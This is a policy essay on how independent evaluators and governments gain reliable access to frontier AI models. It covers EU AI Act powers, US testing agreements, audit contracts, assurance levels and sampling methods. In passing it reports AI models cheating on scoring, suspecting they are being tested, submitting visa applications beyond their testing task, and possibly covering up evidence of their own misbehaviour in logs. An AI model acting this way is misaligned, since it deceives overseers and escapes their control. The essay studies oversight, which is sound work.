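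AI developers face a harder version of this problem, because they can't easily tell a red-teamer's questions from a terrorist's. If a company keeps open every account whose owner claims to be a researcher, terrorists will claim to be researchers too. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic blocked them because their behaviour seemed suspicious, though it did not know whether they meant to make a weapon.

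Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbour protects only conduct that researchers can later show was within the rules, so a criminal would gain nothing from it. This is persuasive for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions, because a company that later identifies an abuser can't take back the answers its model has given.

Longpre and colleagues therefore sketch an account system in which researchers register before testing, giving their name, institution, topics and timetable. If monitoring flags a registered account, the company compares the researcher's queries with her plan. The company may suspend unregistered accounts, but registered researchers who lose theirs can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a decision within about 30 days. In the poison study, even a successful appeal could take as long as the first round of testing.

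Universities or nonprofits could instead vet researchers, issue access keys to those they trust, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already does something similar for research on Meta's user data. This keeps the company from rejecting a study because it dislikes the topic, but the company might accept only a few friendly institutions. Institutions that are responsible for misuse may also turn down the riskiest studies, which are often the most useful.

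Registration has two further drawbacks. It favours people at recognised institutions, and the artist whose account Midjourney kept suspending might not have qualified. It also gives the developer advance notice of what a researcher will test and when. A gatekeeper could avoid this by withholding the plan and telling the company only that the account belongs to a registered researcher.

### Deciding on access in advance

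Safe harbours protect people who already have access. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) argue that companies should explain who will get access and when they will take it away. They found that developers made these decisions case by case, with little explanation or evidence. They recommend that a company include a "Responsible Access Policy" in its safety framework, its published plan for managing the dangers of its models.

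The company would first test what its model can do under each kind of access, since a model that is safe in a chat window may be dangerous once users can fine-tune it. It would then assess the skills, resources and needs of each group of users, and commit in advance to the conditions under which a group gains or loses a kind of access.

Kembery and Reed suggest publishing the results as a grid. The rows are governments, trusted auditors, the research community and the public, and the columns are a chat interface, an API, fine-tuning and downloadable weights. Each cell shows whether the evidence supports allowing access, supports denying it or is still insufficient. A researcher could learn from the grid that academics may fine-tune a model, and from the policy that the company will end this access if tests show that fine-tuning restores dangerous knowledge of biology. She would then know,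 before applying for a grant, what might interrupt her study.

Kembery and Reed fill their proposal's grid with hypothetical values and admit that companies will struggle to predict what malicious users could do. They also warn that a badly run policy could weaken support for legislation without improving decisions about access. A rule for a whole group also doesn't help a member whose account the company suspends by mistake, so researchers would still need a way to appeal.

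A company could also change its access policy at any time, as Anthropic reserves the right to do with its disclosure policy. An access policy would be more useful to researchers if the company promised several months' notice of any change and let studies under way finish on the old terms.

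## What access can governments require?

Governments could give outsiders firmer access than any company's promise, because a developer can change its own access policy whenever it likes but not the law. Few have done so yet. The British and American bodies that test new models before release work by agreement, so a company can refuse. The European Union (EU) has had the power to demand access since 2 August 2026, and it began by sending written questions.

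### Testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make anyone hand over a model. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at which leading AI companies agreed to let governments test new models. In April 2024 Politico reported that several of these companies had still not let the institute test a model before release, and they faced no penalty.

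The institute's access has improved since then. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that only the British institute had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos model directly, while EU officials had met with the company four or five times without getting access. Microsoft signed a testing agreement with the institute that month, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. But even when developers cooperate, the institute has not always had enough time for testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that it had less than a week to evaluate an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

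The American counterpart also began in 2023, as an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the center since 2024, which they renegotiated to fit the new administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five as all the major American developers, but Meta is not among them.

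The agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Companies often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Its staff can work in classified settings with experts from other agencies, which a private evaluator would struggle to offer. Testing whether a model can help to build a weapon may require comparing its answers with secret information, so a developer that wants to know whether its model can do this has a good reason to cooperate.

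A company can legally decline. The center also lacks permanent legal standing, and bills to grant it had not passed by May. That month, the administration was reportedly considering an executive order to make pre-release review mandatory. An order in June instead relied on voluntary participation, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg story.

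Refusing might still hurt a company, because the government is a large customer and can make trouble in other ways. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. That dispute was not about testing, but other developers will have noticed it. Such pressure may well keep companies in the programme, but it doesn't make access reliable, because nobody can say beforehand how much a refusal would hurt a company or whether the government would care.

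In August 2026, the US administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or the starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Keeping the test questions secret would be reasonable, but keeping the whole framework secret means the public can't tell whether a test took place or whether a company refused one.

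The testers can also be unreliable. The American center's director lost his job within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Its budget is $10m a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. AP also cites two former officials who said the center's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House.

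Critics told AP that political appointees could now alter or suppress findings, while others hoped that closeness to the president would bring the center more money. A center that publishes nothing can influence a developer only in private, because customers and investors can't react to findings they don't see.

### The White House Accord and incident reports

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its commitments as voluntary in *AISN #83*, and Duball calls the approach self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The phrase "morally binding" came from Trump.

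Under the Accord, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems do what their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also promised to stop their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The Accord gives the government no right to inspect anything. The auditors work for the companies, which can choose them and set the terms.

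The Accord became somewhat more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

These dates help outsiders notice if a company hasn't hired an auditor. But a company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who sees very little, because the deadline doesn't specify which models, records or staff the auditor may examine. AP reported in November that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies.

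The government has taken a firmer tone about incidents. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website during testing. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, then declared that AI companies must disclose and fix such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

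A month later, officials on the same task force urged federal agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. The change of approach is defensible, because a company will hide an incident if reporting it risks punishment and hiding it usually works. Limiting liability gives companies less reason to hide incidents, but also less reason to prevent them unless the protection covers only those that report promptly. With or without this protection, the company writes the report, so outsiders still need access to its records to learn what it left out.

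American authorities have some compulsory powers under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony when it investigates whether a company has deceived or harmed consumers. Shorouk News reports that it took steps towards legal action over AI safety days after the Accord. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also reveal internal records, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. These powers are strong, but lawyers use them to establish what went wrong. They are too slow to help much in deciding whether a model is safe to launch next month.

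### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act lets officials demand access to general-purpose AI models before anyone has suffered harm. These models can do many kinds of task and include those behind the leading chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

Until August 2026, the European Commission had to rely on developers to give it access voluntarily. In the spring, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while talks with Anthropic about Mythos dragged on. A Commission spokesman would not tell reporters whether it had formally asked for access to Mythos. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies also voluntarily briefed the Commission in July about their models' attacks on other companies, before announcing the attacks.

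Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can now require a developer to supply documents and other information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Act sets no standard deadline, so the AI Office can ask for a short reply quickly and allow more time for a large set of records.

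The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This access could go well beyond black-box testing. The AI Office can then require the developer to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

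A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies, so the percentage takes over once turnover passes €500m. A company with a turnover of €30bn could have to pay €900m. (News reports often quote a maximum of 7%, but that is the Act's general ceiling and does not apply to general-purpose models.)

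These sums are large enough to change a company's decision. But inadequate safeguards carry the same maximum fine, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer that knows its safeguards are poor may therefore have to pay 3% whether it lets the AI Office in or obstructs the evaluation. If it lets the office in, it may also have to fix the safeguards and could lose part of its market, whereas obstructing leaves the office with less evidence against it. Refusing is clearly the worse choice only if the Commission fines refusals close to the maximum and keeps investigating afterwards.

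The AI Office also needs people and equipment to use its powers. It added 38 staff in the summer of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. Until these are ready, a developer could reasonably object to handing over material worth stealing. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect a model like Mythos, its spokesman gave no specifics.

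### Inspections, interviews and internal models

According to Mondaq, Article 75a of the Act lets EU officials inspect premises and interview people, but only in connection with AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Some accounts of the Act suggest a broader power. A system here is a product built on a model. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own models, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

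A chatbot that a developer builds on its own model would seem to qualify. An inspector might therefore be able to interview the engineers who work on the chatbot's filters, but have to rely on Articles 91 and 92 for questions about how the company trained the underlying model. The same engineers may work on both, so the inspector and the company could have long disputes about which article covers which questions.

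Models that a company uses only internally are another uncertain case. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But the duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market. An American developer could argue that a model it uses only internally never reaches that market, even if it uses the model to write code for its next one. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office could not require access to some of the models that METR examined, with the companies' consent, in its 2026 pilot.

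### The first binding requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, less than a month after its powers began. Mondaq describes two sets. In one, the office asked an undisclosed number of developers, including some of the most advanced, about the safety and security of their models, their monitoring of models in use, and independent external evaluations. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data how they complied with copyright rules.

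Other accounts merge the two groups and imply that the Commission questioned all 30 or so companies about safety. Mondaq's account is probably more reliable, because it explains why each group received its questions. AWP reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies asked for information, though such a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

By 11 October, about six weeks after the requests, the Commission was still reviewing the replies. That's a reasonable pace for a new regulator with many documents to read, but slow compared with a model launch. If a company announces a new model two weeks before release, the AI Office is unlikely to finish asking about it in that time. To finish before release, it would have to start much earlier or ask questions about the company's usual practice that apply to every launch.

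When the AI Office requests information, the developer writes the answers, much as OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings matched the company's internal results. A written answer to the AI Office is stronger evidence than that assurance, because a company can be fined for misleading the office, but someone still has to notice that the answer is wrong. For example, if a developer states that its staff review every alert from its misuse monitoring, the AI Office could ask for six months of alert logs, but it might not think to do so without some sign of a problem.

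The Act provides several sources of such hints. AI company employees can report violations confidentially through the Commission's whistleblower tool. Businesses that build products on a model can complain formally about its developer. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission. With these hints the AI Office can concentrate on the companies most likely to have a problem, as Gujarat's pollution regulator did. It doesn't have to tell a company what prompted its questions, but it must state the purpose of a request and allow time for an answer, so the company can prepare. It can still ask for records from before the request.

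### The legal standing of the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but doesn't say an outsider must do it. The provisions about external evaluators are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

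The Code is voluntary. Arab 48 describes it as a tool for showing that a company has met its legal duties, not a substitute for the law or an exemption from it. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. A company that signs and then ignores a provision doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses its simplest argument that it complied.

The Code's safety and security chapter asks signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models. It makes exceptions, for example when a model is as safe as one already assessed, or when the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. The Code also asks companies to give outside evaluators free access to released models and not to sue those who test in good faith. The protection from lawsuits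 resembles the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

The Code calls only for "appropriate" access for pre-release tests, and Charnock and colleagues' three access levels aren't binding. According to Arab 48, the Commission has been advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to allow for it. If it settled on, say, 20 working days, a signatory that allowed only four would find that harder to justify.

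An evaluator who gets four days has no claim of her own under the Code, so she can't insist on more access. She can complain publicly, or tell the Commission and hope that it acts. It may, since it asked developers about external evaluations in its August requests. This gives evaluators some indirect bargaining power, especially with a company that would rather not answer further questions.

### State laws

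American states have so far focused on disclosure. California's 2025 frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These disclosures let outside evaluators compare a company's conduct with its published plan, but don't entitle them to test a model or read the records behind the plan.

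Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. This should give auditors regular work that a developer can't simply cancel. But if developers choose and pay their auditors without further checks, Illinois will repeat the conflict of interest in Gujarat's old audit system. Developers will also know when an annual audit is coming, so the auditor will need access to incident records from the rest of the year.

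Two California bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 let approved private organisations certify developers that volunteered, and offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to grant access, but they could have refused and gone without the protection. AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Registration could help exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it would not give auditors access to developers' systems.

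### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would set duties according to a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and its cosponsors include the Democrat Lori Trahan.

The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit of whether they followed it, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter that criticises the bill but describes its text closely. A company with an undemanding framework could pass this audit easily.

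Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge, on a continuing basis, whether the framework is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Its judgement would have to cover models the company uses internally, which would be hard to assess without seeing how the company uses them. The duty would apply only to companies with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI development spending over the past 36 months. A developer with $6bn in revenue and $8bn in spending would face only the annual audit, even if its model were just as dangerous.

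The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomes this because it would make verifiers accountable for how their work holds up in practice. The risk of losing its licence could also deter a verifier from writing a lenient report to keep the business of the developer that pays it. But the government would have to find out that the report was too lenient. Bova and colleagues' scheme for taking back auditors' payments has the same weakness.

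Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. The bill's emergency powers apply when a catastrophe is imminent. Before then, if a verifier concluded that a company's framework was inadequate, the government might have few ways to force the company to improve it.

The newsletter's main objection is that a shortage of licensed verifiers could delay new models and protect established companies. This is a fair concern, given how few qualified evaluators there are. The bill seems designed with this risk in mind, since it would have Congress's Government Accountability Office examine the verification market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. A shortage might also make developers less able to dictate terms, since they would all need the same few verifiers.

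Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who works on AI in the House, prefers mandatory government review and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. Under his approach, companies would not hire their own examiners. But it would require a government body with far more staff than the American center can afford on $10m a year, and some protection from the political pressure that AP's sources describe.

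In September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said he might combine the bill with other AI bills in time for a December vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Eleven related bills had passed another committee in July, but none had reached the House floor. Trahan's office says the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If it passed, Illinois's audit requirement might therefore end before the first audit.

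### How the regimes compare

| | Who may examine what | How fast | Who pays | Penalty for refusal | Does the developer get a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **British and American testing agreements** | Government testers; models before and after release | By agreement; under a week in one British case | The governments fund their testers | None in law | Yes |
| **White House Accord** | Auditors hired by the companies; scope not fixed | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | The companies | None in law | Yes |
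| **EU information requests (Article 91)** | AI Office; documents and written answers | Each request sets a deadline | The developer bears the cost of answering | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover | Yes, in the request |
| **EU model evaluations (Article 92)** | AI Office or its experts; the model, possibly its source code | Each request sets a deadline | The AI Office funds its testers | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover | Yes, in the request |
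| **EU Code of Practice** | External evaluators; "appropriate" access | "Appropriate" time | Not fixed | None directly; the company must show compliance another way | Yes |
| **California and New York laws** | The state and public; safety plans and incident reports | Incident reports have legal deadlines | The developer | Civil fines | Yes |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Independent auditors | Yearly from 2028 | Not reported | Not reported | Probably, since the audit is annual |
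| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | Auditors; licensed verifiers at the largest companies | Yearly audits; continuing verification | The developer | Not reported | Not reported |

The EU's powers come closest to providing reliable access, because a developer that withdraws its consent halfway through an evaluation risks a fine. But these powers belong to the AI Office, so an independent evaluator benefits only if the office appoints her or takes up her complaint. Even the AI Office can't count on seeing every model before launch. Illinois will probably give auditors a more regular right of access from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers at the largest companies a continuing right.

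None of these regimes clearly provides for unannounced checks of a model. EU product inspections could allow them if inspectors may arrive without notice, and continuing verification under the FRONTIER Act could allow them if verifiers may choose on the day what to examine. The British and American testing agreements, the Accord and the EU Code guarantee neither reliable access nor unannounced checks. California's and New York's laws make developers publish information but let them decide who may check it.

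## How can access be made reliable without making tests predictable?

An agreement can guarantee an evaluator access for a year and let her choose what to examine as the year goes on. Its wording matters a lot because it has to hold in the weeks before a launch, when the company is busiest and has the most to lose from a bad finding.

### When access starts and how long it lasts

An assessment can take place when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced at a time the evaluator chooses. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues set out these options and recommend continuous assessment, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident or important change. They would accept periodic reviews with follow-ups only as an interim measure.

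An event is a useful trigger for access only if the evaluator can tell that it has happened. If the contract grants access after "a serious incident", the developer decides what was serious. "Any alert that staff escalate to an executive" is easier to check against records. For new models, the contract could grant access when employees start using the model in their own work, which may be long before the public launch. Because the developer can move a launch date, the contract could also let the evaluator start some checks herself, for instance by drawing lots each month, since the developer can't change the result of the draw.

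An evaluator needs long notice of a launch but can give the developer short notice of a check. Opening incident records to someone who already has an account takes minutes, but preparing a version of a model without its safeguards may take days. If both required two weeks' notice, the company would have two weeks to tidy its records. The parties can set up accounts, complete vetting and settle legal terms when they sign the access agreement, so that none of these delays a later check. Charnock and colleagues expect these arrangements to speed up investigations after an incident too.

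The minimum time should run from the day the evaluator's access works, and days when it fails shouldn't count. If the company replaces the model partway through, it should keep the old checkpoint available or restart the minimum period. The contract must also set how much computing the evaluator may use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, raising a model's token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest limit. An evaluator with twenty days but little computing could therefore badly underestimate a model's abilities.

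### What she may examine, and who decides

Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. Besides its public products, a developer may have internal research models, previews for partners and versions for particular customers. A contract that covers "every model employees use" is therefore safer than one that lists three products. Similarly, if the contract names staff by role, the evaluator keeps access to the head of monitoring even when the person in that job resigns.

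Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also want the developer to grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluator that reason. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, by contrast, OpenAI decides each time whether to grant further access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. The developer then knows in advance what will be assessed, but for some claims this does little harm. Suppose a company claims that its staff review every misuse alert within a day. If it can't tell which alerts the evaluator will check, its best preparation is to review them all on time. Tests of claims about a model's behaviour are easier to prepare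 for, so the evaluator has to keep the test questions private.

She should also have time for questions outside the agreed claims, perhaps a fifth of her working days. Otherwise she may see a problem in the records and have no right to pursue it.

A developer can also learn an evaluator's questions by watching her work. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments where the developer can't observe or influence the tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions a simpler measure, "zero-data retention", which OpenAI has offered where needed. Under this arrangement, the company doesn't store what the evaluator sends to the model.

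### Substitutes, appeals and refusals

Some systems will be unavailable for good reasons. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous someone could make it by fine-tuning. OpenAI thought few outsiders had the infrastructure for such large experiments, so it ran them itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the experiments. OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting others.

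A review of this kind is a reasonable substitute, but the evaluator has to rely on the company's data. An earlier checkpoint or extra days later may suit her better. She should choose the substitute, because a developer that chooses it has less reason to get the original system working.

Brundage and colleagues recommend rapid escalation and an independent mediator for disputes. Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee responsible for responding to findings and send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. Eventually, they would also take the worst cases to a government body as a last resort. An outside mediator seems better for disputes about access, because the board may share the company's interest in refusing. Speed matters as much as independence, because an appeal that takes three weeks of a four-week assessment amounts to a refusal. The contract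 could give the company two days to reply and the mediator five, and add the lost days to the end of the assessment.

The evaluator should be able to publish a list of refused requests, giving the kind of information, the company's reason and the effect on her conclusions, without revealing the information itself. Developers have more reason to grant requests when outsiders can see their refusals. With a full list, the evaluator also doesn't have to judge which gaps readers need to know about. METR had to make that judgement, which it calls subjective, in its pilot with four companies, and a number of supporting details were omitted from the report without any note.

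Older contracts can prevent evaluators from reporting which promised access they didn't get. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, an evaluator must keep the agreement's terms confidential and get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. She therefore couldn't freely tell readers even what access she had been promised.

### Four levels of assurance

How much of this an evaluator needs depends on how much she is willing to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and each level in the table also includes the access listed for lower levels. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates in the last column are their forecasts from January 2026.

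| | Access | Time | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | API access to several versions, with written reasoning, token probabilities and filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Grey-box access; samples of logs; decision records; computing records; interviews across departments | Months | That the sampled areas are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1m or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
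| **AAL-3, high** | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the computing hardware; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Continuous | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

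Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no evidence of a dangerous ability. At AAL-2, she might also report that she had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one launch. She could expect to catch most deliberate concealment only at the top two levels.

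Brundage and colleagues list unannounced inspections only at AAL-4, alongside technology that doesn't exist yet, because they mean visits to physical facilities by auditors who suspect deliberate fraud. Choosing records without warning is much easier, because an AAL-2 auditor already has access to samples of logs and decisions and needs only the right to pick them herself.

### METR's terms and OpenAI's playbook

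In October 2026 METR set out what it calls its current principles for working with AI companies. Its proposals are about the evaluator's rights and include private interviews and disclosure of refused access. OpenAI's playbook, published in May, is mainly about whether a test result means what it seems to mean.

OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with another model. The choice affects the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. A comparison needs the same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses, for every model. A test of what one model can do needs the strongest credible harness, because a weak one may hide an ability.

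Evaluators should also check whether a model cheated on the scoring, refused the task, knew the answers from its training, faced a broken question or deliberately did badly, because any of these can distort the results. METR's raw results for GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.5 showed no sign of deliberately doing badly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected it was being tested.

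METR and OpenAI agree that readers need to know the conditions of a test. OpenAI wants reports to give the model, settings, tools, safeguards and budget, subject to confidentiality, while METR also wants them to say what the developer withheld. The playbook sets no minimum time or notice period and gives no right to interview staff. In September OpenAI said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, as Reuters reported, but it did not specify how much access assessors should get.

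OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding tool. This makes sense, since an outsider with a few weeks may not know how to get the most from a new model, but it also lets OpenAI foresee part of the set-up. An evaluator can limit this problem by using Codex for one run, her own harness for another, and questions that OpenAI has never seen for both. OpenAI recommends private or new tasks where possible.

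Charnock and colleagues ask for detailed reports to be published at least every quarter, with a narrow right to redact them, which is close to METR's position. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the company, while evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. A new evaluator therefore needs Anthropic's approval to publish criticism, which may discourage criticism in the report that matters most for the evaluator's reputation.

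The agreement between METR, Brundage and colleagues, and Charnock and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* has eight authors, four of whom also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did three METR employees. Many of them would also gain work or influence if developers adopted their proposals. OpenAI has the opposite interest, so the points it agrees with them on, such as setting scope and access beforehand, are probably the easiest to turn into common practice.

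### Drawing a random sample

Suppose a developer makes 40 release decisions a year, including updates and internal releases, and in four of them somebody skipped a required safety test. An evaluator picks n of the 40 at random and reads the records. Her chance of missing all four is

C(36, n) / C(40, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a sample of 5, she misses all four 57% of the time, so she has a 43% chance of catching at least one. With a sample of 10 the chance rises to 70%. She would need 17 records for a 90% chance and 21 for 95%.

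If a company skips the test in four of its 40 decisions every year, a sample of 10 will miss all four 30% of the time. The chance of missing them two years in a row is only 9%, which may be enough to deter the company. But a clean sample is much weaker evidence than it seems. If the evaluator finds nothing wrong in 10 records, she can be 95% confident only that the company skipped the test in fewer than 10 of the 40 decisions.

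She can often improve her chances by sampling more heavily where she expects skipped tests. Suppose that 10 of the 40 decisions were major launches with tight deadlines, and that three of the four skipped tests were among them. If she draws five records from those 10 and five from the other 30, her chance of catching at least one skipped test rises from 70% to 93%. If she has guessed wrong and all four are among the other 30, it falls to 54%. Sampling some decisions that look safe limits the damage from a bad guess. It also means the company can't count on routine releases going unchecked.

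Sampling works only if the company's list of decisions is complete. The company should hand over the list before the evaluator draws the sample, so that it can't remove an entry she has picked. She can check for omissions by comparing the list with other evidence, such as public launch dates or records of computing use. Computing records help because it is hard to carry out a large training run or operate a widely used model without leaving a trace in them.

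Saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, need a different method. If the developer picks which ones to test, it could offer those that behave best. If an unwanted behaviour appears in 10 consecutive checkpoints out of 100, a random sample of 10 has a 67% chance of including at least one of them. The evaluator can guarantee including one by choosing a random starting point among the first 10 and then taking every tenth checkpoint. The developer still can't predict which checkpoints the evaluator will test, but it has to store all 100.

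Some questions about logs don't need sampling. If a monitoring system was off for two weeks, an evaluator who reads the logs for 30 random days of the year has about a 71% chance of picking at least one of the missing days. Counting the entries for every day would reveal the gap. Sampling is better for questions that take human judgement, such as whether staff responded sensibly to an alert.

Logs may also be wrong. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. A company whose AI agents can edit the logs can't offer an evaluator reliable records, even if all its staff are honest.

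### Is the tested model the one in use?

An evaluator may spend a month on one version of a model while customers use another. The simplest check is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file containing the model's weights. If the tested file and the file on the company's servers produce the same code, they are almost certainly identical. Even a harmless change, such as compressing the weights to save money, produces a different code. The evaluator also needs a way to confirm that the servers are running the file she fingerprinted.

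For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures, which compare how two models behave. For example, an evaluator could send the same question many times to the tested model and, from an ordinary customer account, to the public one. If the tested model gives a certain answer 70% of the time and the public one 60%, the gap could easily be chance with 100 replies from each, since it is only about 1.5 times the standard error. With 500 replies from each, it is more than three times the standard error. Using many different questions makes the comparison more sensitive.

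An evaluator's account should not identify her as one, because the company could otherwise send her questions to the tested model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Ordinary accounts don't give access to models that only employees use, so she would have to question those through the tools that staff use.

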